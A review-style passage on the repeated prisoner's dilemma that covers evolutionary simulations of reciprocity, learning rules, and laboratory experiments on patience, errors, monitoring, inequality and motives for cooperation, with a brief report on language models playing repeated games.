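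*Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two strategies that summarise the whole history of play, in games where players make mistakes. Under cumulative reciprocity, a player cooperates unless the other player's defections outnumber their own by more than a set margin. Under coordinated reciprocity, a player defects until the two have made the same move often enough, and then cooperates, much like the password machine in the previous section. Cumulative reciprocity does slightly better when only these two strategies compete. But it lets unconditional cooperators spread, and coordinated reciprocity then exploits them and takes over.

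### How errors and memory change the outcome

When cooperation rises and falls over time, its average level can still be high or low. Researchers usually study this level with the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b. Cooperation evolves more easily when b is higher relative to c.

*Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (Sun, Su and Wang, 2025) considers families of strategies that respond to the last few rounds. In the model, new strategies appear so rarely that each one either takes over or dies out before the next arrives, and payoffs have only a weak influence on whom players copy. Cooperation counts as favoured if players cooperate more than half the time in the long run.

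In a large population where everyone meets everyone, no benefit is high enough to favour cooperation in a single game. If the game repeats endlessly without errors, players who respond only to the other's last move need a benefit b more than 5 times the cost c. The threshold falls to about 2.2 times c if they also take account of their own last move. Networks, where players meet only their neighbours, can make cooperation easier. In a network where a single game would require a b/c ratio of 10, repetition lowers it to 3.4 for the first kind of player and 1.9 for the second.

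When players respond only to the other's last move, any error rate above zero removes the whole advantage of repetition. A likely reason is that in an endless game even very rare errors eventually leave two tit-for-tat players cooperating only half the time. Players who also consider their own last move still benefit from repetition when errors are rare, but frequent errors make repetition harmful to cooperation.

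Longer memory helps cooperation, provided the relationship is likely to last. William Press and Freeman Dyson argued in 2012 that a longer memory gives no advantage over a player with a short one. Sun and colleagues find that longer memory does help when strategies compete in a population. When relationships are short or errors are common, cooperation does better if players look only at what the other player did.

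### When evolution reaches the highest payoff

Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, reports much more cooperation under much worse conditions. The simulated players have strategies that give a probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the last one or two rounds. These probabilities range from 0.01% to 99.99%, so no strategy is perfectly reliable. In each generation, every player picks a random partner for an endlessly repeated game. A player then has a 1% chance of adopting a new random strategy. Otherwise, they compare payoffs with another random player and are more likely to copy that player's strategy the better it has done.

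Players' payoffs stayed low in many versions of the prisoner's dilemma when the population was 100, but a population of 1,000 reached the highest possible average payoff in every version, even where that required taking turns exploiting each other. In a donation game where cooperating costs about 95% of the benefit it gives, players who remembered two rounds typically reached 54% of the maximum in a population of 100, 97% in 1,000 and 99% in 10,000. Cooperation remained high until the cost reached 99.7% of the benefit.

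Nowak's explanation relies on the same drift that drives indirect invasions. Cooperation usually ends because players who reciprocate gradually become too lenient. In a large population, frequent new strategies keep the community varied, which slows this drift. They also shorten the periods of defection, because a strategy resembling tit-for-tat soon appears. If new strategies appear more than about 5% of the time, they overwhelm selection and cooperation falls again.

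These results seem to conflict, but the models differ in several ways at once.

| | Mistakes | How often new strategies appear | Influence of payoffs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| García and van Veelen | None | 1 in 10,000 | Offspring in proportion to payoff | Cycles |
| Sun and colleagues | From none to frequent | Almost never | Very weak | Cooperation favoured only if b/c is high enough |
| Nowak | Very rare | 1 in 100 | Strong | Near the maximum payoff in large populations |

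The theorem on indirect invasion shows that cooperation can always break down, which is consistent with Nowak's measurements of how much of the time it lasts. García and van Veelen concluded that the way players explore new strategies affects the level of cooperation more than how clever the strategies are. Nowak's results probably differ from those of Sun and colleagues mostly because of the strength of selection and the supply of new strategies. When payoffs hardly affect whom players copy, even a much better strategy spreads slowly.

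The word "simple" in Nowak's title also refers to a modelling choice that affects his results. New strategies in his main model tend towards extremes, because each probability has a one-third chance of being as low as possible and a one-third chance of being as high as possible. When he drew the probabilities evenly instead, few games reached the maximum. People who try something new may well prefer clear rules, but they probably don't pick at random from the whole range of strategies. Nowak cites two earlier studies in which new strategies that stayed closer to existing ones led to less cooperation.

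### Learners who want more than their own payoff

Players can also improve their strategies by trial and error with the same partner. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021), McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues studied pairs who start with random strategies that depend on what happened in the last round. At each step, a selfish learner considers a slightly altered version of their strategy and adopts it if it raises their own payoff. In a donation game with benefit b = 2 and cost c = 1, only about 6% of 100,000 selfish pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and most ended in constant defection.

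McAvoy and colleagues compared this with a rule they call fairness-mediated team learning. A team learner adopts some changes because they raise the pair's total payoff and others because they narrow the gap between the two payoffs. It gives fairness more weight when the gap is wider. Most pairs of one selfish learner and one team learner ended up cooperating.

This works even when both players start by always defecting. They then get the same low payoff, so the team learner tries to raise the total and begins to cooperate now and then. The selfish learner gains by exploiting this, which creates a gap between their payoffs, and the team learner responds by cooperating only when the other does. Cooperation is then also the selfish learner's best reply.

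Both goals, a high total payoff and fairness, are necessary. Learners who cared only about the total ended up cooperating unconditionally with a defector, and learners who cared only about fairness reached equal but low payoffs. Learners who combined fairness with selfishness did about as well as purely selfish ones.

McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules compete, with the more successful rule spreading through the population. If players judge a rule after fewer than about 20 learning steps, the choice of rule is a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone would do better if all were team learners, but each player always earns more by learning selfishly. After about 60 steps, team learning earns more whatever rule the other player uses, and it replaces selfish learning even from a starting share of one in a thousand. The same happened in every prisoner's dilemma they tried. Selfish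 learning could survive in some other games, where two selfish learners already reach the highest total payoff but may share it unequally. The contest included only these two rules, so a third rule might replace team learning.

### Language models as players

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved a version of Friedman's theorem for several changes to the rules of a game, including repetition, and then tested these changes on six large language models. The models played four games, among them the prisoner's dilemma, and were told to maximize their own points. In the repeated games δ was 0.8 and each model saw the last three rounds. On a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates, the average payoff was 0.07 in single games and 0.59 with repetition. In a simulated population where better-scoring models gradually replaced the others, the average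 rose to 0.99 with repetition and fell to 0.02 without it. In the prisoner's dilemma, changing δ to 0.7 or 0.9 made little difference, and neither did showing the models two or four rounds. The result for δ is consistent with the theory, because with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 grim trigger needs a δ of only 1/2, and all three values were above that.

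## Experiments on whether patience produces cooperation

Experimenters can't run an endless game in a laboratory, so they end each game at random. After every round, the game continues with a fixed probability that all the participants know, and this probability serves as δ. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced the method in 1978. In Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), a participant rolled a four-sided die in front of everyone. If three of the four faces meant another round, δ was 0.75 and a game lasted four rounds on average.

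The method reproduces the chance of another meeting but not impatience, because rounds are seconds apart and everyone collects the money at the end. Because participants know that an experiment can't run into next year, Reinhard Selten and others objected that the game has a last round after all, and that cooperation should unravel from it. But cooperation doesn't fall towards the end of sessions, and when Dal Bó asked people to estimate a game's length, 93% gave the correct average or a lower number. Players may still act on their own estimate of δ, so comparisons between a low and a high δ are more reliable than tests of an exact threshold.

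Experimenters can also make a game longer at the same overall discount rate by shrinking the payoffs by a fixed percentage each round and letting chance end the game only later. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) found that people defect more, and use grim trigger less, when they expect a longer interaction at the same discount rate, although in theory the length should make no difference.

### More future, more cooperation

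The first experiments found a weak effect of patience on cooperation. When Roth and Murnighan raised the continuation probability from 0.105 to 0.895, first-round cooperation rose from 19% to 36%. In their second study, it rose from 18% to 37% as the probability increased to 0.5, then fell to 29% as the probability increased further. But their participants were playing against the experimenter, their pay wasn't proportional to their points, and they played each kind of game only once.

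Dal Bó had 390 students play each other for money, with a new partner in every game. After the first three games of each kind, they cooperated 9% of the time in single-round games, 27% at δ = 0.5 and 38% at δ = 0.75. To test whether longer games alone increase cooperation, Dal Bó had other groups play exactly one, two or four rounds, the average lengths of the games that ended at random. In the first round, 46% cooperated at δ = 0.75, compared with 35% in games of four known rounds. By the fourth round, the rates were 35% and 11%.

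Dal Bó also used two payoff tables that differed only slightly. In both, defecting on a cooperator paid 100 points and cooperating with a defector paid 10. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection paid 65 and 35 in the first table, and 75 and 45 in the second. The critical discount factor is 0.54 for the first table and 0.45 for the second, so at δ = 0.5 steady cooperation is an equilibrium only with the second. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first table and 19% with the second.

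These participants played at most ten games of each kind. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 students play between 23 and 77 games each, always with the same payoffs and δ. In the one condition where δ was below the critical level, first-round cooperation fell from 29% in the earliest games to under 6% after about 110 rounds of play. Where δ was above it, cooperation rose only from 39% to 50%.

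*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) later pooled 15 experiments with 2,415 participants. In their first game, 34% of participants cooperated in the first round when cooperation was not an equilibrium, and 51% did when it was. By the fifteenth game, these rates were 17% and 53%. Inexperience also explains the weak early results. For Roth and Murnighan's payoffs, the pooled data imply that raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increases first-round cooperation by 13 percentage points in a person's first game and by 61 points in their fifteenth.

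In games with a random ending, a δ above the critical level is close to necessary for cooperation among experienced players. A few cooperate without it, but most learn not to. It is not sufficient, because about half of the players in the favourable conditions still defect.

### How sure of the partner a player must be

The critical discount factor is calculated on the assumption that each player knows the other is using grim trigger. Real players have to guess, a problem game theorists call strategic uncertainty. A simple way to measure it is to suppose that the partner either uses grim trigger or always defects, and to calculate how likely grim trigger must be for cooperation to have the higher expected payoff.

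In the running example with δ = 0.75, a game lasts four rounds on average, so the expected totals are as follows.

| | Partner uses grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player uses grim trigger | 3 × 4 = 12 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Player always defects | 5 + 3 = 8 | 4 |

Grim trigger earns 4 more than always defecting against a cooperative partner and 1 less against a defector. It is the better choice if the partner is more than 20% likely to be cooperative, because at 20% the expected gain (0.2 × 4) equals the expected loss (0.8 × 1). At δ = 0.5 a game lasts two rounds on average. Both strategies then earn 6 against grim trigger, while grim trigger still earns 1 less against a defector, so it does as well as defecting only if the partner is certain to be cooperative. In general, if a game lasts N rounds on average, the required probability is 1/(2N − 3), which is 50% at δ = 0.6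 and about 6% at δ = 0.9. Above δ = 0.6, cooperation is risk-dominant, meaning it is the better choice for someone who thinks both kinds of partner are equally likely.

The sucker's payoff S strongly affects this measure but not the critical discount factor. If S were −15 instead of 0, the critical discount factor would still be 1/2, but a player at δ = 0.75 would lose 16 against a defector and would have to be 80% sure that the partner would cooperate. Matthias Blonski, Peter Ockenfels and Giancarlo Spagnolo ran an experiment with equivalent payoffs, and very few people cooperated. They proposed judging a game by how far δ lies above the level at which cooperation becomes risk-dominant.

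Dal Bó and Fréchette prefer to use the required probability itself. The table gives it for the six conditions of their 2011 experiment, in which a player earned 50 points for defecting against a cooperator, 25 when both defected and 12 for cooperating with a defector. The last two columns show first-round cooperation.

| Mutual cooperation pays | δ | Critical δ | Required probability that the partner is cooperative | First game | All games |
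|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.72 | Cooperating never pays | 34% | 10% |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 48 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

In the first game, people seem to respond mainly to the payoffs. Across all games, cooperation rises almost steadily as the required probability falls. The distance between δ and its critical level predicts cooperation less well. For example, the distance is greater in the third row than in the fifth, but cooperation is lower in the third.

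Risk dominance isn't sufficient for high cooperation either. Dal Bó and Fréchette compare two conditions in the pooled data, both with δ = 0.875 and both making cooperation risk-dominant. In one, cooperating was worthwhile if a player thought the partner was at least 5% likely to cooperate. In the other, the threshold was 35%. By the seventh game, 86% cooperated in the first condition and about a third in the second. Their measure ranks the existing experiments so similarly to Blonski and colleagues' measure that the data can't show which is better.

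Luck also affects cooperation. After meeting a partner who cooperated in the first round, people are 12 percentage points more likely to start the next game by cooperating, although they will probably face someone else. After a game that happened to last ten rounds longer, they are 6 points more likely to do so. Chance can therefore push similar groups in different directions. In the nine sessions of the 2011 experiment where cooperation was risk-dominant, cooperation rose in six and fell in three.

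### Removing the uncertainty

If people departed from the theory only because they were unsure what their partner would do, they would follow it once that doubt was removed. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) told participants they were playing a computer that used grim trigger and explained the strategy. The payoffs gave a critical discount factor of 1/2, as in the running example. The best plan was to cooperate in every round if δ was above 1/2 and always defect if it was below.

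Only 1% to 3% of participants, depending on the sample, did this throughout. But first-round cooperation rose sharply with δ, from 10% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7 among students, and from 26% to 74% among online workers. These responses were much stronger than in comparable experiments between people, so doubt about the partner seems to hold cooperation back. However, about a quarter of participants defected at δ = 0.7 even though the computer was certain to cooperate, and realistic levels of risk aversion don't explain this.

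Participants also made mistakes later in the games. Between 40% and 54% cooperated at least once after defecting, which could only lose them money because the computer kept defecting after their first defection. Many cooperated for a while and then defected in a round they guessed would be the last, although the chance of an ending was the same in every round. This became more common with practice. It makes experiments between people harder to interpret, because players who suddenly defect after steady cooperation may be guessing that the game is about to end, not responding to their partner.

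### Strategies and beliefs

A player's moves reveal only part of a strategy. If two people cooperate throughout, nobody learns whether either would have punished a defection. Researchers therefore look at many games by the same people and estimate which mixture of strategies would most probably produce the observed moves, allowing for mistakes. Dal Bó and Fréchette also asked participants directly to choose complete strategies, in an experiment published in 2019 and summarised in their survey. The relative payoffs were the same as in the table above, and the percentages are the shares of participants who chose each strategy.

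| Mutual cooperation pays | δ | Always defect | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat, but defect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 53% | 6% | 5% | 14% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 47% | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| 32 | 0.90 | 14% | 17% | 39% | 7% |
| 48 | 0.50 | 25% | 36% | 19% | 3% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 12% | 35% | 30% | 0% |

These choices broadly agreed with the estimates from the same people's moves. Across the pooled experiments, always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat account for most play. Hardly anyone cooperates unconditionally. So people support cooperation with punishments, as the folk theorem requires, but many choose tit-for-tat, whose threats aren't generally subgame-perfect. Win-stay lose-shift, which does well in simulations with errors, is rare.

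Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asked participants in every round how likely their partner was to cooperate. One group played games of exactly eight rounds, and the other played games that continued after each round with probability 7/8, which also last eight rounds on average. The answers were mostly accurate. After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, players put the chance that their partner would cooperate in the eighth above 95% if the ending was random and below 60% if they knew that round was the last.

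People's beliefs were too pessimistic at the start of games with a random ending and too optimistic near the end of games with a known last round. Beliefs still differed between people after a lot of practice, and most people's strategies were close to the best reply to their own beliefs. Experience doesn't remove these differences easily, because the situations that would reveal a partner's strategy seldom arise. This helps explain how defectors and conditional cooperators can coexist for dozens of games without either group learning that it is wrong.

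### Games with a known last round

Laboratory players cooperate even where backward induction rules it out. In earlier studies, Selten and Rolf Stoecker found that players began defecting sooner as they gained experience, while James Andreoni and John Miller found that they began later.

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed the data from five experiments and added their own, in which participants played up to 30 games of four or eight rounds. They found two kinds of learning that pull in opposite directions:

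1. Beginners switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice they learn to cooperate until a chosen round, as long as the partner does too, and to defect from then on. This removes many early defections, so cooperation in the first rounds goes up.
2. Someone who expects a partner to defect from round six does best to defect from round five. The chosen round therefore moves forward.

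In eight-round games with a mild temptation to defect, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90%. Among pairs who got past the first round, the most common point of first defection came about one round earlier for every ten games played. Embrey and colleagues simulated longer play, using estimates of how each participant learned. Some early-round cooperation remained after 1,000 simulated games, though it was still falling. In their three other conditions, where the games were shorter or the temptation stronger, it soon fell below 10%.

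Under Kreps and colleagues' theory, late cooperation would come from a few people who reciprocate regardless of their payoff. When Embrey and colleagues removed the most cooperative participants from the simulation, cooperation unravelled only a little faster. Overoptimism seems to matter more. In the eight-round games of Aoyagi and colleagues, about 80% of players would have earned more by cooperating less than was optimal given their beliefs.

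The number of rounds affects cooperation mainly by changing how much players can gain or lose by cooperating. In the running example, grim trigger and constant defection earn the same totals over exactly four rounds as in a random game that lasts four rounds on average, so the required probability is again 20%. With eight rounds it is about 8%. This calculation ignores the option of defecting only at the end, but it predicts first-round cooperation. Embrey and colleagues compared four-round games with mild payoffs and eight-round games with harsh ones, chosen so that the required probability was about 40% in both. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between them and was mostly between 40% and 60%. If people cooperated because they couldn't reason back through many rounds, the longer game should have produced more cooperation.

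### Is the folk theorem empirically irrelevant?

In Enfascination's blog post *Economic game theory's "folk theorem" is not empirically relevant*, a researcher who studies how people learn in games goes beyond the standard complaint that the theorem predicts nothing. The researcher argues that it has nothing to offer the study of behaviour because "it can't be falsified", and invites readers to suggest a way to falsify it.

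Experiments can test the theory, though not the proof, by setting δ too low for steady cooperation between players who want only money. Dal Bó's two payoff tables were a test of this kind. The theory implies that people would cooperate more often with one table than the other, so equal cooperation with both would have counted against it. Likewise, cooperation in the 2011 experiment could have stayed at 29% where it was not an equilibrium, but it collapsed. The standard assumptions have failed other tests, against the grim-trigger computer and in games with a known last round.

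The blog's complaint is much stronger when δ is above the critical level. The theorem then allows cooperation rates of both 19% and 85%, and the difference between them depends on how much a player risks by trusting a stranger, which isn't part of the theorem. To get a more precise prediction, many applied economists assume that players will reach the best equilibrium available to them. In the 2011 experiment, that assumption implies nearly full cooperation in five of the six conditions, but only one came close.

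## Experiments that relax one assumption at a time

In the experiments on patience, the computer carried out every move exactly as the participant chose it, and both players saw the result. Other experimenters have added errors, hidden information or unequal payoffs to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, or have measured participants' generosity and reasoning alongside their play.

### When moves go wrong

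Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied execution errors by having a computer reverse some moves at random. The 384 participants played games that continued after each round with probability 7/8, so a game lasted eight rounds on average. In the main conditions the computer reversed each move with probability 1/8, and everyone knew this. Participants learned when the computer had reversed their own move. They saw what their partner had done, but not what the partner had meant to do. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner received 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the group.

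With errors this frequent, two players who always intend to cooperate both do so in only 77% of rounds. A pair using grim trigger, which never forgives a defection, would therefore start punishing after about four rounds on average.

When cooperating gave the partner only 3 points, constant defection was the only Nash equilibrium, and participants cooperated 32% of the time. When the benefit was larger, cooperation was an equilibrium, and they cooperated 49% to 61% of the time. In those conditions participants were slow to retaliate, cooperating in 63% to 77% of the rounds right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in games without errors. They were also somewhat more willing to resume cooperation after it had broken down. In a survey afterwards, many wrote that they gave their partner the benefit of the doubt after a first defection.

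Treating a single defection as a mistake was sensible as well as kind. Suppose a partner is equally likely to be a cooperator, who always intends to cooperate, or a defector, who always intends to defect. If the partner has cooperated twice and then defected, they are seven times as likely to be a cooperator who erred once as a defector who erred twice.

The most common cooperative strategies were tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, and versions of grim trigger that wait for two or three consecutive rounds with a defection before defecting permanently. In *Who cooperates in repeated games*, Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014) later published estimates of how many participants used each strategy and what it would earn against the mix of strategies in that group. In the table, "lenient" strategies wait for a second or third defection before retaliating.

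| Benefit to the partner (cost 2) | Overall cooperation | Used a lenient strategy | Always defected | Points per game from tit-for-two-tats | Points per game from always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 18% | 29% | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 49% | 60% | 17% | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 61% | 59% | 14% | 14.7 | 11.3 |
| 8 | 59% | 57% | 23% | 29.7 | 21.0 |

Leniency raised earnings when the benefit was 5 or 8, and made almost no difference when it was 4. Leniency also leaves a player open to exploitation. In the running example, someone who alternates between defecting and cooperating against tit-for-two-tats averages 4 a round instead of 3 and never triggers punishment.

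Nearly a quarter of the participants in the last row always defected, although this cost them almost a third of what they could have earned. Fudenberg and colleagues suspect that these participants hadn't finished learning. Someone who expects everyone else to defect does best by defecting too, and so seldom finds out how partners would have responded to cooperation.

Two predictions did badly. Fudenberg and colleagues chose the benefit of 8 to make win-stay lose-shift an equilibrium even with errors, because evolutionary models favour that strategy, but few people used it. They think most people find it strange to cooperate right after both players have defected. Risk dominance, which predicts cooperation well in games without errors, did less well here. Tit-for-tat is risk-dominant against constant defection only when the benefit is 5 or 8, so cooperation should have jumped between 4 and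 5, but the largest jump came between 3 and 4.

The clearest test of the effect of errors comes from three groups that all had a benefit of 8. Overall cooperation was 78% without errors, 82% when the computer reversed one move in 16, and 59% when it reversed one in eight. Even this comparison mixes two effects, because errors make it harder to tell a slip from a betrayal and also lower the average payoff from intended mutual cooperation, here from 6 to 5.25. The comparison of leniency is less controlled, because some of the games without errors came from other experiments with different payoffs and shorter games. FORRT's atlas of replications lists one repeat of *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Colin Camerer and colleagues in 2016, which found a significant effect in the same direction.

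### When players see different things

Both players in that experiment saw the same moves, so neither had to guess what the other had seen. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2019), Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette kept the stage game fixed and changed only the information about past moves. Participants saw the actual moves, a noisy signal that both players received, or a noisy signal that only they received. They sustained cooperation in all three conditions. With noise, their strategies were more complex and more lenient, which reduced their losses from the noise. According to the 2015 version of the paper, participants with private signals were also less forgiving than those with public ones.

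Private signals are the hardest case for the theory, because a player who expects cooperation has a reason to dismiss a bad signal as an error. The participants seem to have overlooked early bad signals but eventually punished. They may have been reluctant to forgive because a player with private signals can't be sure that the other knows a punishment is over. But researchers infer strategies from moves, so the results can't show whether people reasoned about what their partner had seen or became more tolerant when information was poor.

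In theory, players with private signals can also solve the problem by talking. Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler tested communication in 2024, in games where signals showed moves correctly 90% of the time. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), who follow that design in their own experiment in *Playing Against the Machine*, report that a chat before the game raised cooperation by 53 percentage points in the condition with the best information. When players could chat before every round, at least 94% used lenient and forgiving strategies, however good the monitoring was.

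### Are cooperators generous?

Leniency could also come from kindness. To check this, Dreber and colleagues had most of the participants in the main error conditions play a dictator game at the end of the session. Each divided $6 between themselves and a stranger from a later experiment, who had no say in the split. Of those who played, 45% gave something, and the average gift was $1.07.

In the condition where constant defection was the only equilibrium, people who gave money cooperated about 16 percentage points more than people who gave nothing. Where cooperation was an equilibrium, the difference was about 4 points, which could easily be due to chance. Givers weren't more lenient in any condition. If anything, where cooperation paid, people who gave nothing were slightly less likely than givers to always defect.

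This pattern fits the theory, in which altruism lowers the patience that cooperation requires and so matters most when selfish players are almost patient enough to cooperate. The evidence for the contrast is fairly weak, though, because the condition without a cooperative equilibrium had only three sessions, and its difference from the others was statistically significant only after Dreber and colleagues controlled for characteristics such as gender and age. The dictator game came last, so people's earnings could have affected their gifts, but accounting for earnings didn't change the result.

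Dreber and colleagues then asked whether dislike of inequality could explain the strategies people chose. They calculated how much someone with an envy weight of 2 and a guilt weight of 0.6 would value the outcomes of each strategy. In the condition with the smallest benefit, this person would do best to always defect, as a selfish person would, so inequality aversion can't explain why some participants cooperated there. In the other conditions, the best choice was to defect first and then copy the partner, which at most 5% of participants did. Simple altruism, with a weight of 0.22 on the partner's points, fits behaviour fairly well when the benefit is 3. When the benefit is 8, the same weight favours cooperating almost unconditionally, which few people did.

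Backhaus and Breitmoser (2021), in *Inequity Aversion and Limited Foresight in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, came to a different view after reanalysing 12 experiments. They found three types of player: defectors, cautious cooperators and strong cooperators. Each type's strategy hardly changed between experiments, but a higher δ meant fewer defectors and relatively more strong cooperators. To explain these strategies, they worked out how much players must value each situation in the game, and the values implied that players look only a few steps ahead and dislike inequality. For such players the dilemma becomes a coordination game, in which the best move is to match the other player. They keep cooperating after both have cooperated, keep defecting after both have defected, and randomize after a round in which only one cooperated.

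The two studies apply the same theory differently. Dreber and colleagues fixed the weights on envy and guilt in advance and applied them to the total earnings from a game, whereas Backhaus and Breitmoser inferred preferences from players' moves. When Dreber and colleagues applied envy and guilt round by round instead, the recommended strategy for the two largest benefits changed to a lenient form of grim trigger, though only 2% to 5% of people used it. Backhaus and Breitmoser's inference is limited because nobody measured how much these players disliked inequality, and other motives, such as fear of being exploited, might have led to similar moves.

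### When one player gains more

A more direct test is to make the payoffs from mutual cooperation unequal. Bland, Bochet and colleagues (2023) did this with 770 students in *Cooperation Under the Shadow of Inequality*. They varied only those payoffs. Defecting on a cooperator always paid 10, mutual defection 3 each and cooperating with a defector 0. The table shows the critical discount factor for players who care only about money and for players with an envy weight of 1.2 and a guilt weight of 0.5, the typical values in an earlier experiment.

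| Mutual cooperation pays | Critical δ, money only | Critical δ with envy and guilt | First-round cooperation at δ = 0.1 | First-round cooperation at δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 each | 0.14 | 0 | 40% | 70% |
| 6 each | 0.57 | 0 | 11% | 34% |
| 9 to one player, 6 to the other | 0.57 | None below 1 | 12% | 32% |
| 9 and 6, swapping roles every round | 0.44 | 0.48 | Not tested | 50% |

The player who gets 6 faces the same choices in money terms in the second and third rows, but in the third row the partner gets 3 more. Bland and colleagues measured a median envy weight of 1.5 among their own participants. A player with that weight would value unequal cooperation at 6 − 1.5 × 3 = 1.5, less than the 3 from mutual defection, and would never agree to it. Yet cooperation was almost the same in the two conditions, at both values of δ. In the last row, swapping roles produced more cooperation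 than an equal 6 each, as the money payoffs predict, whereas it should have produced less if envy mattered.

The players who got 9 in the unequal condition had the same payoffs as players in the first row, but 43% of them always defected, compared with 12% in the first row. They probably expected their partners, who had less to gain, to defect.

Before the repeated games, participants chose between equal splits of various sizes and keeping 20 points while another person got nothing. Those who gave up more for an equal split, which Bland and colleagues interpret as guilt, were generally more likely to cooperate. This was true whether or not cooperation was an equilibrium, though the effect was less reliable where it was. The dictator game of Dreber and colleagues had suggested a narrower role for guilt. Envy, measured by the smallest offer a person would accept in an ultimatum game, had no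 effect.

One possible explanation is that people who reject low offers are objecting to unfair treatment, whereas here the experimenters imposed the inequality. The design therefore separates dislike of unequal results from the wish to punish a greedy partner. It doesn't show what would happen if one player could choose how to divide the gains, as often happens in a cartel or a treaty.

### Kindness when little is at stake

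A known last round gives researchers another way to look for unselfish motives, because a selfish player has no reason to cooperate in it. In Chakraborty's *Motives Behind Cooperation in Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, 90 students played five-round games. Each round, payoffs fell to three quarters of their previous value for one group and to one quarter for the other. Defecting on a cooperator gained a player 600 units in the first round, but only about 2 units, less than a Canadian cent, in the last round of the game that shrank faster.

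Three kinds of unselfishness lead to different behaviour at that point:

- Altruists value a fixed fraction of the partner's payoff. Both the gain from defecting and the harm it does shrink together, so altruism gives no reason to cooperate more as the stakes fall.
- People with a sense of duty get a fixed satisfaction from cooperating. Once the payoffs are tiny, this outweighs them, whatever the partner does.
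- Efficiency-seekers get a fixed satisfaction only when both players cooperate, so they should cooperate late in the game if they expect the partner to.

With the faster decline, first-round cooperation was lower (27%, compared with 41%), but last-round cooperation was higher (23%, compared with 12%). In the last two rounds of the faster game, participants cooperated 61% of the time if their partner had just cooperated and 12% if not. Chakraborty estimated that 40% to 49% of participants were selfish, 36% to 45% were efficiency-seekers, 6% to 20% were altruists, and at most 4% acted from duty. The selfish players could still cooperate early to build a reputation, as in the theory of Kreps and colleagues.

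In the faster game, when both players had cooperated in the fourth round, 93% cooperated in the last. Inattention to choices worth less than a cent would not explain this rate, because a selfish player who chose carelessly would cooperate at most half the time.

The estimated satisfaction from mutual cooperation was worth about 300 units, which was too little to outweigh the gain from defecting in the first round but enough to outweigh it by the second. This agrees with Rabin's assumption that feelings about fairness matter most when the stakes are small. The same people might therefore behave selfishly in a last round with much more money at stake. Because mutual cooperation is the fair outcome as well as the efficient one, players described as "efficiency-seeking" may also be motivated partly by a liking for equality or a wish to return a favour.

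### The missing measure of spite

None of these experiments measures spite directly, and Dreber and colleagues named it as a topic still to investigate. Their dictator game could not detect spite, because spiteful and merely selfish people would both give nothing. Someone who rejects a low ultimatum offer gives up money to make another person poorer, but may do it out of envy or a sense of justice.

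Spite could explain the people who always defected where cooperation was profitable. A rough calculation makes this doubtful for the condition where cooperating cost 2 points and gave the partner 8. Ignoring errors, a spiteful player facing grim trigger would prefer to defect only if they subtracted more than 80% of the partner's points from their own. That would be extreme spite for 23% of participants, so mistaken beliefs about partners seem more likely.

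Chakraborty's results give some indirect evidence against one model he considered, in which a player's goodwill falls each time the partner defects and can eventually turn into spite. Under that model, groups that cooperate less at the start should also cooperate less at the end, but cooperation in the game with faster-shrinking payoffs started lower and ended higher than in the other game.

### Playing against a known program

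In the experiment by Duffy and colleagues, participants played against a computer that used the grim-trigger strategy. They had little reason to be kind or spiteful toward it, and they knew what it would do. They only had to choose between taking 120 points now and 30 in each later round, or 75 in every round. If people depart from the best plan here, the cause must lie in how they think about the future.

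Each of the 100 students in the study's sample played 24 games, and in eight of them the chance of another round was high enough to make cooperation the best choice. On average, the students began 11.5 games by cooperating, 44% too many. At least some people evidently cooperate below the critical discount factor because they misjudge the trade-off. Economists often attribute this cooperation to kindness, which surely explains some of it in games between people.

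Duffy and colleagues explain these errors with a model of limited attention. A person starts with a habit from life outside the laboratory and then tries to work out what this particular δ implies. If the habit-based estimate has a variance of V and the calculation has an error variance of N, the person gives the calculation a weight of

V/(V + N).

A person whose calculation is as uncertain as their habit gives each a weight of one half. If N is three times V, the weight on the calculation falls to a quarter, and the person reacts only weakly to a change in δ.

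The data broadly fit. Students with higher scores on a test of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong responded more strongly to δ and earned more. They were also less likely to make the clearest mistake, cooperating after they had defected. Among low scorers, people who described themselves as patient cooperated more, although their own patience was irrelevant to games lasting a few minutes. High scorers' weakness was that they were more likely to try to guess the last round and defect in it. Guessing right every time would have earned 4,680 points, compared with 4,050 from the best plan, but few people earned more than 4,050.

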